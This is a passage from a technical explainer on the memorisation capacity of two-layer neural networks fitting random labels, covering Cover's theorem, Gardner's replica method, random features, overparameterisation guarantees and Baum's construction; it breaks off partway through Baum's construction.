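# How well two-layer neural networks memorise random labels, by sample count, hidden width and input dimension

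## Fitting random labels with a two-layer network

A two-layer neural network is a classifier with one hidden layer of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes an output from the input, and a weighted sum of these outputs gives the prediction. Such a network normally trains on samples whose labels are related to their inputs, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In a random-label experiment, researchers instead assign each label by coin flip, so the network can get its training labels right only by memorising them.

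How many random labels a two-layer network gets right depends largely on the number of training samples n, the number of hidden neurons m (the width of the network), and the input dimension d, which is how many numbers describe one sample. For example, how many neurons does a network need to memorise 10,000 randomly labelled samples in 100 dimensions?

Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, looked for the smallest network able to compute "arbitrary and random functions". The subject became prominent after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) reported, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, that standard image classifiers fit randomly labelled training sets perfectly or nearly so. Networks that do well on new data can evidently memorise too, which made it worth knowing how much a given network can memorise.

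### The network

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, write the network as

f(x) = Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x + b_j),

where the sum runs over the m neurons. The input x is a list of d numbers. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j, also of d numbers, and a bias b_j. It multiplies each input coordinate by the matching weight, adds the products and the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function ψ, the activation. The output weight a_j then sets how much the neuron counts, and in which direction. For binary labels the prediction is the sign of f(x), either +1 or −1.

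*Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (Vershynin, 2020) treats the two activations that matter most here. The threshold function gives 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives max(0, t). The points where w_j·x + b_j = 0 form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. A threshold neuron's output depends only on which side of the hyperplane x lies. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 on one side and a number that grows with the distance from the hyperplane on the other. The network's m hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, and f is constant inside each cell for threshold neurons but can vary linearly for ReLUs.

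Many theoretical papers simplify this formula. *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) drops the biases, fixes half of the output weights at +1 and half at −1, and trains only the first layer. With ReLUs, fixing the size of the output weights does not alone limit what the network can compute. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so w_j and b_j can absorb the size of a_j, leaving only its sign. But the paper also holds all the weight vectors to the same length, which does limit the network because it prevents giving some neurons more weight than others.

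### The data

A random dataset consists of random inputs x_i and labels y_i drawn independently of them, with each label equally likely to be +1 or −1. The input distribution varies between papers. Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, draws every coordinate from a Gaussian distribution, as do Nishiyama and Ohzeki. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, draws inputs uniformly from the surface of a sphere. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019), in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, use inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1.

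The choice between Gaussian and spherical inputs hardly matters. A Gaussian vector points in a uniformly random direction, so dividing it by its length gives a uniformly random point on the sphere. In a network without biases, this division scales every w_j·x by the same positive factor, so the sign of f(x) doesn't change with either threshold neurons or ReLUs. With biases, the equivalence is no longer exact, but in 100 dimensions the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary by only about 7%.

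Comparing the number of neurons with the input dimension d makes sense only if the inputs spread through all d dimensions. Vershynin gives the extreme case where all the points lie on one line, and a network with d inputs is no better than a network with one. Each threshold neuron then switches at a single place on the line, so the prediction of a network with m neurons can change sign at most m times along it. Random labels change between about half of all neighbouring pairs, so fitting n points takes at least about n/2 neurons, roughly 5,000 in the example, however large d is.

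The usual condition that rules out such cases is general position, which Bubeck and colleagues state as "any hyperplane contains at most d points". Gaussian and spherical inputs satisfy it with probability one. Inputs of ±1 usually violate it badly, since about half of them have +1 as their first coordinate and therefore lie on the same hyperplane. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, that hyperplane contains about 5,000 points, while general position allows at most 100. A theorem that assumes general position may therefore not hold for such data. The difference matters less in calculations for very large networks, because a weighted sum of many ±1 coordinates behaves much like a Gaussian.

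### Why training accuracy measures memorisation

A new sample's label is a fair coin flip, independent of the training set, so any prediction is correct with probability 1/2, regardless of the network's width or training time. On a test set of 10,000 samples, the measured accuracy typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point due to chance.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, observed this in convolutional networks, which have more layers and a structure suited to images. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on photographs with labels drawn at random from ten classes. Accuracy on unseen photographs stayed near chance (10%). The networks' predictions came to agree on the training photographs, but on unseen ones they became more confident and differed more between networks, so predictions outside the training set depended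 on the random starting weights.

Training accuracy, the share of training samples that the network labels correctly, behaves differently. A network with weights fixed before the coin flips would also score about 1/2 on the training set, give or take half a percentage point for 10,000 samples. Any score well above that must come from fitting the weights to these particular labels. With real labels, the same score would reflect both memorisation and any rule the network had learned, and it would be hard to separate the two.

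High training accuracy on random labels shows that the network has memorised them but leaves the mechanism open. It does not imply that the network stores each sample separately. Attri and Guth found that, at a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes through the data needed for 95% training accuracy fell as the training set grew, even when the images were random pixels. If the network stored each sample independently, the number of passes should not have changed.

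Studies also differ in how they define a fit. Daniely counts a sample as memorised if f(x_i) has the right sign, that is, if y_i f(x_i) > 0. Bubeck and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires f(x_i) to be numerically close to y_i, with a total squared error of at most εn when the labels are ±1. This guarantees a training accuracy of at least 1 − ε, because an output with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from its label and so adds at least 1 to the total squared error, which means at most εn samples can be wrong. The converse does not hold, since a network can get every sign right while its outputs are far from ±1.

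### Counting parameters

The first layer has md weights, one for each pair of neuron and input coordinate. With m biases and m output weights, the network has m(d + 2) parameters, of which the first-layer weights make up a fraction d/(d + 2). That is a third in one dimension and 98% in 100 dimensions. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, leave the output weights untrained for this reason, noting that including them would complicate the notation and leave the results essentially unchanged. Vershynin also omits the biases and output weights from the count.

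What remains is a comparison of n labels with md weights. Their ratio is the load,

α = n/(md),

the number of samples per first-layer weight. It lets one compare networks of different sizes. Baldassi and colleagues study a sparser design, in which the neurons divide the input coordinates among themselves and each coordinate feeds only one neuron. The first layer then has d weights in all rather than md, and the load is n/d, still samples per weight.

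A single neuron can typically fit random binary labels up to a load of about 2, twice the limit suggested by counting parameters. Making f(x_i) equal y_i exactly for every sample means satisfying n equations, and with md adjustable parameters one expects to manage that only if md is at least n, which is a load of at most 1. This heuristic is too strict for binary labels because a correct sign requires only an inequality, which a range of outputs can satisfy for each sample.

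### Three questions about fitting

The claim that a network "can fit n samples" may mean that it can fit every possible labelling of them, that it can fit typical random labellings, or that a training procedure actually finds a fit. The largest such n can differ a good deal between these three meanings.

Under the strictest reading of memorisation, a network must be able to fit every one of the 2ⁿ ways to put binary labels on n points. Vershynin defines memory capacity this way, as the largest n for which the network can realise any labels on a general set of n points. The VC dimension is the largest n for which this holds on at least one set of n points, so memory capacity cannot exceed it.

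To fit random labels with high probability, a network needs suitable weights for almost all labellings, but not for every one. With 10,000 samples and two possible labels for each, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ labellings. A network could be unable to fit 10³⁰⁰⁰ of them, and a random labelling would still be one of these only about once in twenty billion draws. Baldassi and colleagues describe the standard picture, in which very large networks have a sharp threshold called the capacity, α_c. Below this load, fitting weights exist with probability approaching one, and above it there are none. The capacity can be well above the load at which the first unfittable labelling appears.

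Knowing that a fit exists, in either sense, does not provide a way to find the weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, but it may get stuck. The usual method is gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, as Nishiyama and Ohzeki point out, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds a fit when one exists. A procedure's trainable capacity is the largest load at which it still reaches a perfect fit. Unlike α_c, this depends on the procedure as well as the network, and a better optimiser or longer training may raise it. It cannot exceed α_c, but it may exceed the largest load at which every labelling has a fit, because random labels are seldom the hardest to fit.

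A successful run proves that some weights fit the random labels in that dataset, but a failed run doesn't prove that none do, because the optimiser may have missed them. Nishiyama and Ohzeki relied on this asymmetry when they tested their calculation of α_c. Their experiments could not confirm the value, but a trained network that reliably fitted random labels above it would have counted against the theory.

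Montanari and Zhong assume random inputs but allow arbitrary labels. They analyse a simplified, linear version of the network, for which gradient descent efficiently finds a fit whenever one exists. In two papers, Daniely assumes that both inputs and labels are random and analyses gradient training directly. A bound proved in one of these settings may not hold in another.

Vershynin also mentions a relaxed notion, fractional memory capacity, which requires the network to fit only a given share of the labels. Beyond α_c, only such a partial fit is possible, and the best achievable training accuracy lies between 1/2 and 1.

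### How many neurons for 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions?

With n = 10,000 and d = 100, the load is simply 100/m.

| Neurons (m) | First-layer weights (md) | All parameters | Load (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 1 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 2 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 100 |

The most obvious approach uses 10,000 neurons, one for each sample. Parameter counting suggests that about 100 could be enough, and fewer might do because the network only has to fit signs, not exact values. People train networks of this size in practice. One of the networks in Nishiyama and Ohzeki's experiments had 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and the training-set sizes they tried included 10,000 samples. The single neuron at the bottom of the table would have to store 100 labels per weight, which it cannot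 do. Its exact limit has been calculable by hand since the 1960s.

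## How many random labels a single neuron can memorise

Leaving out the bias for now, a single neuron can classify an input x by the sign of w·x. It fits a dataset if w·x_i has the same sign as y_i for every sample. For n fixed inputs in d dimensions, all 2ⁿ labellings are equally likely, so the chance that some weight vector fits random labels is C(n,d)/2ⁿ, where C(n,d) is the number of labellings the neuron can produce.

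Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, traced the exact formula for C(n,d) to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who was counting the regions into which hyperplanes divide space. Cover used the formula to explain Koford and Brown's experimental finding that a linear threshold neuron can store about two random patterns per weight.

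### Counting the labellings

The weight vectors form a d-dimensional space. The first sample divides this space along the hyperplane w·x_1 = 0. Weight vectors on one side label the sample +1, and those on the other side label it −1. Each further sample adds another hyperplane through the origin, and together the n hyperplanes cut the space into wedge-shaped regions. Weight vectors in the same region label all samples the same way, and weight vectors in different regions label at least one sample differently, so C(n,d) is the number of regions.

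In two dimensions the hyperplanes are lines through the origin, and n different lines make 2n regions. A neuron with two inputs can thus produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four samples.

For higher dimensions, the proof adds one sample at a time. The new sample's hyperplane cuts some of the existing C(n,d) regions into two parts, which agree on all the old samples and differ on the new one. In the regions it misses, the old labels already determine the new one, so the count grows by the number of regions cut.

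That number comes from looking inside the new hyperplane, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. The old hyperplanes cross it and divide it into pieces, one for each region that it cuts. Since these are n hyperplanes through the origin of a (d − 1)-dimensional space, they make C(n,d−1) pieces. Hence

C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d−1).

The starting values are C(1,d) = 2, because one sample can get either label, and C(n,0) = 0, because a neuron without weights produces no labelling. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, solves the recursion by substituting it into itself. Two substitutions give

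C(n,d) = C(n−2,d) + 2C(n−2,d−1) + C(n−2,d−2),

and further ones keep producing the rows of Pascal's triangle as coefficients. After n − 1 substitutions only counts for a single sample remain. Each of these is 2 if at least one dimension is left and 0 otherwise, so

C(n,d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} binom(n−1, i),

where binom(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n − 1. This is the function-counting theorem, also known as Cover's theorem.

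### From the count to a probability

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips produce at most d − 1 heads. The flips correspond to steps in the recursion, not to the labels. In *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) solve the recursion by counting paths. Each of the n − 1 steps either keeps the current dimension (tails) or lowers it by one (heads), and a path counts only if at least one of the d dimensions remains at the end.

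For n inputs in general position in d dimensions, the chance that a single neuron without a bias can fit random labels equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 fair coin flips. When n ≤ d, there are too few flips to get d heads, so the neuron can fit every labelling. At n = d + 1, there are exactly two labellings it cannot fit. At n = 2d, the number of flips is 2d − 1, which is odd, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. Each is equally likely to be the one that does, so the chance of a fit is exactly 1/2.

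For a neuron with 20 inputs, this works out as follows:

- With 20 samples, it can fit any labels.
- With 30 samples, the chance is that of at most 19 heads in 29 flips, or 96.9%.
- With 40 samples, it is 50%.
- With 60 samples, at most 19 of 59 flips may be heads, and the chance is only 0.43%.

Even for a single neuron, the limit depends on what "can fit n samples" means. If the neuron has to fit every labelling, the limit is 20 samples. At 21 samples it fails on two of about 2.1 million labellings, so it will almost always fit a random one. At about 40 samples, it fails on random labels half the time.

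### Why the limit becomes sharp at two samples per weight

Cover also describes the result as a waiting time. Randomly labelled samples arrive one at a time until no weight vector fits them all. The largest number of samples the neuron can fit has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get d heads. Its mean and median are both 2d.

The standard deviation of that waiting time is √(2d), which grows more slowly than the mean. For 20 inputs the limit is 40 samples, give or take about 6, and for 100 inputs it is 200, give or take 14. With 10,000 inputs it would be 20,000 give or take only 141. Measured as a load n/d, the spread is √(2/d), which shrinks from 0.32 to 0.14 to 0.014 in these three cases. The chance of a fit therefore falls over an ever narrower range of loads around 2:

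| Load (n/d) | Chance of a fit, d = 20 | Chance of a fit, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.969 | 0.99998 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0043 | 0.000000003 |

In the limit of large d, the chance is 1 at any load below 2 and 0 at any load above it, so the capacity of a single neuron is α_c = 2.

Training can reach this limit, so a single neuron's trainable capacity equals its capacity. The perceptron rule changes the weights whenever the neuron gets a sample wrong, and Cover notes that it finds a fit in finitely many steps if one exists. The number of steps can become very large close to the limit.

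The running example is far beyond what a single neuron can be expected to memorise. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the formula shows that one neuron can produce about 10²⁴⁰ of the 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings, so its chance of fitting random labels is about one in 10²⁷⁷⁰.

Adding a bias changes little, because it acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. A neuron with d inputs and a bias therefore behaves like one with d + 1 inputs and no bias. With 20 inputs and 40 samples, the bias raises the chance that the neuron can fit the labels from 50% to about 63%. With 100 inputs, it raises the number of samples at which that chance is 50% from 200 to 202.

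### Gardner's volume

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the same capacity in 1987 and 1988 by measuring the size of the regions in weight space instead of counting them as Schläfli had. The length of w doesn't affect the sign of w·x, so it is enough to consider weight vectors on the unit sphere. Gardner's V is the fraction of this sphere whose weight vectors fit the data. Without samples V is 1, and adding a sample can never increase it. The capacity is the load at which V typically reaches zero.

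Urbanczik (2002) points out in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* that averaging V over random labels does not reveal this load. The average is 2⁻ⁿ at any load, because the regions of the 2ⁿ possible labellings together cover the whole sphere. Above a load of 2, almost all labellings have no volume and a tiny minority share the entire sphere. With 20 inputs and 60 samples, for example, 0.43% of the labellings share it, and their average volume is more than 200 times the overall mean. To describe a typical labelling, Gardner needed the average of ln V, which these exceptions affect much less.

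Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, and the replica method gets around this through powers of V. If k is a whole number, V^k is the probability that k weight vectors, chosen independently from the sphere, all fit the same dataset. These vectors are the replicas. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Average over the data while holding the replicas fixed. For Gaussian inputs the result depends only on the overlaps between replicas, meaning their dot products.
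2. Let d become large at a fixed load. One set of overlaps then dominates the average.
3. Assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, q. This assumption is known as replica symmetry.
4. The resulting formula also makes sense when k is not a whole number, so let k shrink to zero. There (V^k − 1)/k turns into ln V.

The method isn't a proof because of its last step. The derivation covers only whole numbers of replicas, and two functions can agree at all whole numbers and still differ in between. Replica symmetry is a further assumption, and Urbanczik notes that it fails for a single neuron above capacity, where one looks for the weights with the fewest errors.

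For large d, (ln V)/d comes out as the minimum over q of

½ [q/(1−q) + ln(1−q)] + α E[ln H(−z√(q/(1−q)))].

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, E is the average over z, and H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The first term depends only on the geometry of the sphere, and the second depends on the samples. The minimising q is the average overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from those that fit the data, so it starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the vectors that fit converge on a single direction.

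The capacity follows from what happens near q = 1. The first term grows like 1/(4(1−q)) times 2, and the second falls like 1/(4(1−q)) times α, so their sum behaves like

(2 − α) / (4(1−q)).

If α is below 2, the expression rises to plus infinity as q approaches 1. Its minimum is finite and lies at some q below 1, so a positive volume of weight vectors fits the data. If α is above 2, the expression falls to minus infinity, so the volume is zero. The replica method therefore gives α_c = 2, which Schläfli's count also gives by a different argument.

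This agreement was good evidence for the method, at least for one neuron, and others later confirmed the calculation without replicas. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived it by adding one sample or one weight to a large system and working out how the rest responds. In this derivation, replica symmetry amounts to assuming that, across the weight vectors that fit the labels, individual weights vary almost independently of one another, and so do the margins by which different samples get their correct labels. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001), in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, proved the volume formula.

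*Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023) attributes much of the success of such proofs to convexity. Convexity means that any weighted average of two weight vectors that fit the data also fits the data, so the fitting vectors form a single region without gaps. Two-layer networks lack this property, which makes the replica results for them much harder to prove.

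Gardner's approach is more laborious than counting, but it also works for problems where the recursion fails, such as a neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. There are 2^d such weight vectors, so they can produce at most 2^d labellings, and the capacity cannot exceed 1, compared with 2 when the weights can vary continuously. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) recounts that Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of about 0.833 in 1989, and *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) lists this prediction among results that mathematicians have since proved.

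### The same count for any fixed features

The recursion assumes only that every set of d inputs is linearly independent, which is what general position means for a neuron without a bias. The count does not depend on the distances between the inputs or the distribution they came from.

The theorem therefore also applies to a neuron that receives transformed inputs. Let φ(x) be a list of p features computed from x by a rule that does not depend on the labels. If the transformed inputs are in general position, the neuron can produce C(n,p) labellings, and its capacity is two samples per feature. Adding a bias is the simplest case, with φ(x) = (1, x).

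Cover's report applies this to curved boundaries. A neuron that receives a constant, all the coordinates and all products of two coordinates, including squares, can separate samples with quadratic surfaces. In 100 dimensions this gives 5,151 features, so the probability of fitting random labels is one half at 10,302 samples. With these features, one output neuron can fit 10,000 random labels with a probability of about 99.9%. With only the raw inputs, it almost certainly cannot.

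When the inputs are not in general position, the neuron can produce far fewer labellings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) bounds the count using r, the number of dimensions that the (transformed) inputs span, and s, the largest number such that any s of them are linearly independent. If s equals r, the neuron can produce exactly C(n,s) labellings, and if s is smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(n,s) and C(n,r). For example, inputs with 100 coordinates that lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, and are in general position within it, have a halfway point of 20 samples instead of 200.

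Breaking the condition does not always affect the capacity this much. Inputs with coordinates of ±1 also break it, but Mézard's calculation for such inputs still gives a capacity of 2 in the limit of large d.

A hidden layer with random, untrained weights is also a fixed φ, with one feature per neuron. Once training adjusts that layer to the labels, the features are no longer fixed, and the theorem does not give the network's capacity.

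## Networks with at least as many hidden neurons as samples

A two-layer network with n hidden neurons can fit any labels on n samples, provided that no two samples have the same input. If two identical inputs have different labels, no network can fit both. The hidden layer only has to produce n features that are linearly independent across the samples, because some choice of output weights then fits the labels.

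### The rank argument

Let Φ be the matrix of hidden outputs on the training set, with n rows and m columns and entries

Φ_ij = ψ(w_j·x_i + b_j).

Column j lists the outputs of neuron j on all n samples. If a is the list of output weights, the network's predictions are Φa, so an exact fit means solving

Φa = y,

which is n linear equations in m unknowns. If n of the columns are linearly independent, Φ has rank n and there is a solution for every y.

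Bubeck and colleagues prove that n neurons can always reach this rank if ψ is not a polynomial. Every choice of w and b gives a possible column, and together these columns span n-dimensional space. If they did not, some nonzero vector c would be perpendicular to every column, and therefore to the predictions of every two-layer network, however wide. But wide networks with a non-polynomial ψ can approximate any continuous function, including one that equals c_i at each x_i. The predictions of such a network are close to c, so they cannot be perpendicular to it. Since the columns span the space, some n of them form a basis, and the neurons that produce them make up the hidden layer.

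This choice does not depend on the labels. The same hidden layer works for all 2ⁿ labellings and only the output weights change, so the network can fit n samples even in the strictest sense. The result predates this proof. Bubeck and colleagues attribute it to Bach (2017) and trace a version with n + 1 neurons back to 2006.

Polynomial activations fail because, beyond some width, extra neurons no longer increase the rank of Φ. With ψ(t) = t², each neuron computes a quadratic function of the input, so the rank is at most the number of quadratic features, which is 5,151 in 100 dimensions. A network with this activation therefore can't fit 10,000 arbitrary values exactly, however wide it is.

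### A construction with 2n + d parameters

The rank argument leaves open which neurons to use. Zhang and colleagues gave an explicit choice for ReLUs, in which all n neurons share the same weight vector w:

1. Project every input onto a line by computing z_i = w·x_i. A random w keeps distinct inputs distinct with probability one.
2. Number the samples so that z_1 < z_2 < … < z_n.
3. Choose switching points t_j with t_1 < z_1 < t_2 < z_2 < … < t_n < z_n, and let neuron j output max(0, z − t_j).
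4. Solve for the output weights one at a time.

The last step works because neuron j outputs 0 on every sample before the j-th, so the matrix Φ is triangular, with positive numbers on its diagonal. The first equation contains only a_1, the second contains only a_1 and a_2, and so on.

Take the four inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) with labels +1, −1, −1 and +1. This is the exclusive-or problem, which a single neuron cannot solve even with a bias. The weight vector w = (2, 4) projects the inputs to 0, 2, 4 and 6, and −1, 1, 3 and 5 can serve as switching points. The equations are

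a_1 = 1
3a_1 + a_2 = −1
5a_1 + 3a_2 + a_3 = −1
7a_1 + 5a_2 + 3a_3 + a_4 = 1.

Solving from the top gives output weights of 1, −4, 6 and −4, so the network is

f(x) = max(0, z+1) − 4 max(0, z−1) + 6 max(0, z−3) − 4 max(0, z−5), with z = 2x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two input coordinates.

The construction has 2n + d parameters, made up of d numbers in w, n switching points and n output weights. In the running example this is 20,100, while a network with 10,000 neurons can have up to 1,020,000.

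The construction needs enormous output weights because projecting 10,000 points onto one line crowds them together. If the inputs come from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions and w has length 1, the closest two neighbours with opposite labels are typically less than 10⁻⁸ apart. The function f must change from +1 to −1 within that gap, so the sizes of the output weights must add up to at least 200 million. Bubeck and colleagues measure a network's total weight by multiplying the size of each neuron's output weight by the length of the vector containing its input weights and bias, then adding up the results. They show that for random data a total of order √n, or roughly 100 here, is necessary and nearly sufficient for an approximate fit. The construction is therefore useful as a proof but a poor guide to the weights that training would find.

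If the network only has to match the signs of the labels, the same projection works with about half as many neurons. It needs at most one neuron for each place where the label changes along the line, plus one more, or about 5,000 neurons for 10,000 random labels. Unlike in the exact construction, the switching points depend on the labels.

### Random features

In a random features model, the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the output weights. It needs about n hidden neurons to fit exact values but only about n/2 to fit random signs.

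With fewer than n neurons, the possible predictions Φa fill only an m-dimensional part of the n-dimensional space, and a typical list of labels lies outside it. With n or more random neurons, Φ typically has rank n, so the network can fit any labels. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. The training error fell to zero once the model had more than about 100 ReLU neurons. These were the photographs' real labels, but the rank condition doesn't depend on the labels. The paper's method for reconstructing the photographs from the trained weights needed far more neurons, on the order of nd, which is about 300,000 here.

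If the network only has to match the sign of each label, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of two samples per output weight. With 10,000 samples and random hidden neurons, the chance of fitting random labels perfectly is about 0.1% with 4,850 neurons, 50% with 5,000 and 99.9% with 5,150.

The theorem requires the feature vectors to be in general position, which ReLUs do not strictly guarantee. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, prove that almost all datasets meet this requirement if and only if no region of positive volume has feature vectors that span fewer than m dimensions. ReLU networks do have such regions, because the features inside one cell of the hyperplanes are linear functions of the input and so span at most d + 1 dimensions. General position fails if too many samples fall into the same cell. This practically never happens in the running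 example, because each of the 5,000 random hyperplanes separates two typical inputs about half the time. It is a more serious concern in low dimensions.

The difference between n and n/2 also appears in training, where it depends on the loss, the function that training minimises. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) states that a linear model can memorise random labels for at most one sample per parameter with the square loss and two with the hinge loss. The square loss penalises any deviation from ±1, while the hinge loss ignores a sample once its output has the right sign by a set margin.

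A random features model with between 5,000 and 10,000 neurons can thus have a perfect fit that least squares does not find. With m neurons and n samples, least squares projects the label vector onto an m-dimensional space that does not depend on the labels. Each sample's own label contributes about m/n to its output, and the other labels add roughly Gaussian noise with variance (m/n)(1 − m/n). The training accuracy of least squares is therefore about the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below √(m/(n−m)), which is 84% with 5,000 neurons and 99.9% with 9,000.

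All these figures assume well-spread inputs. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, prove that two successive random ReLU layers can make any finite set of labelled points linearly separable, but the width in their theorem grows steeply as points with different labels get closer together.

### Why gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks

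When only the output weights change, training is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the first layer makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent might not find a fit even if one exists. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) gave one of the first proofs that it does find one if the network uses ReLU and is wide enough.

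They fixed the output weights at random signs, scaled the network's output by 1/√m, and trained the first layer on the squared error. Let u be the list of the network's n outputs. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the outputs follow

du/dt = K(y − u),

where K_ij is x_i·x_j times the share of neurons that are active on both sample i and sample j. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number, the error shrinks exponentially to zero. K changes during training, because neurons switch on or off for some samples as their weights move. The proof shows that in a wide network these changes are too small to matter, given inputs of length 1:

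- At the start, K is close to its average over all random initial weights. The smallest eigenvalue of that average, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
- The smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2 if no weight vector moves by more than about λ₀/n².
- Each weight vector moves by at most about n/(λ₀√m), because a wider network spreads the same correction over more neurons.

The movement stays within the limit if n/(λ₀√m) is smaller than λ₀/n², which requires m to exceed about n⁶/λ₀⁴. For 10,000 samples, the factor n⁶ alone is 10²⁴.

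The mechanism also appears at ordinary widths. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with Gaussian labels drawn independently of the inputs. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and their weight vectors stayed closer to their initial values.

A network whose weights barely move behaves almost like its neural tangent model, the linear model obtained by expanding the network to first order around its initial weights. This model has md adjustable weights for n equations, and fitting it is again a convex problem. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Song extended this kind of guarantee to deep networks and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses only part of the data at each step. They proved that training reaches 100% accuracy if the width exceeds a polynomial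 in the number of samples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs, but conceded that their polynomials are "quite large" and may not apply in practice. In *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues put the requirement at order n²⁴ parameters for a fixed depth, which is 10⁹⁶ in the running example.

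These widths came from the method of proof, not from observed failures of narrower networks, and are now mainly of historical interest. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) lowered the requirement to about n² parameters and noted that, in practice, a constant multiple of the number of samples often seems to be enough. Song and colleagues reduced the requirement to n^(3/2) parameters for smooth activations, with both layers trained. The table applies three of these results to 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions. It omits constants, logarithms and factors such as λ₀, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

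| Guarantee | Requirement | Neurons in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ neurons | 10²⁴ |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | n² parameters | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | n^(3/2) parameters | 10⁴ |

Later guarantees require fewer than one neuron per sample. Daniely proved that, for n random Gaussian inputs of dimension d, gradient training can memorise the labels with about n/d neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For deeper networks, *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) gives a guarantee that requires the number of parameters to grow only slightly faster than linearly in n.

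If the dimension is very high, even fewer neurons are enough. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) show in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that a width proportional to log n is enough when d is at least of order n². The inputs are then nearly perpendicular, and each sample mainly needs one neuron that starts out active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so the chance that some sample has no such neuron falls exponentially with the width. But in 100 dimensions, this result covers only about ten samples.

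### The unused first-layer weights

With 10,000 neurons, the running example has a million first-layer weights. The construction with 2n + d parameters gives every neuron the same 100 weights, and random features keep the weights at their initial values. In the very wide networks of the early guarantees, training adjusts the first-layer weights but hardly changes any of them.

As a result, these methods gain almost nothing from a higher input dimension. With 1,000 dimensions instead of 100, they would still need 10,000 neurons to fit 10,000 samples exactly and about 5,000 to match random signs, although each neuron would have ten times as many weights. A random features model memorises at most about 2/d labels per first-layer weight, or 0.02 when d = 100. Parameter counting suggests that about 100 neurons are enough at that dimension, but using so few requires fitting the weight vectors w_j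 to the data, as the constructions with about n/d neurons do.

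## Networks with fewer hidden neurons than samples

About n/d hidden neurons are enough to fit any binary labels on n samples in general position in d dimensions. Baum proved this for threshold neurons in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* by assigning d samples to each hyperplane. For 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the construction needs about 100 hidden neurons instead of 10,000.

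### Baum's construction

A hyperplane can pass through any d points in d dimensions, just as a line can pass through any two points in the plane. If the samples are in general position, a hyperplane through d of them contains no others. Bubeck and colleagues give a short version of the construction:

1. Take the label that fewer samples have, say +1, and divide the samples with this label into batches of d.
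2. For each batch, find the hyperplane u·x = b that passes through all of its samples.
3. Enclose the hyperplane in a slab so thin that no other sample lies inside. Two threshold neurons do this, because ψ(u·x − b + τ) − ψ(u·x − b − τ) is 1 within a distance of about τ from the hyperplane and 0 elsewhere (with u of length 1).
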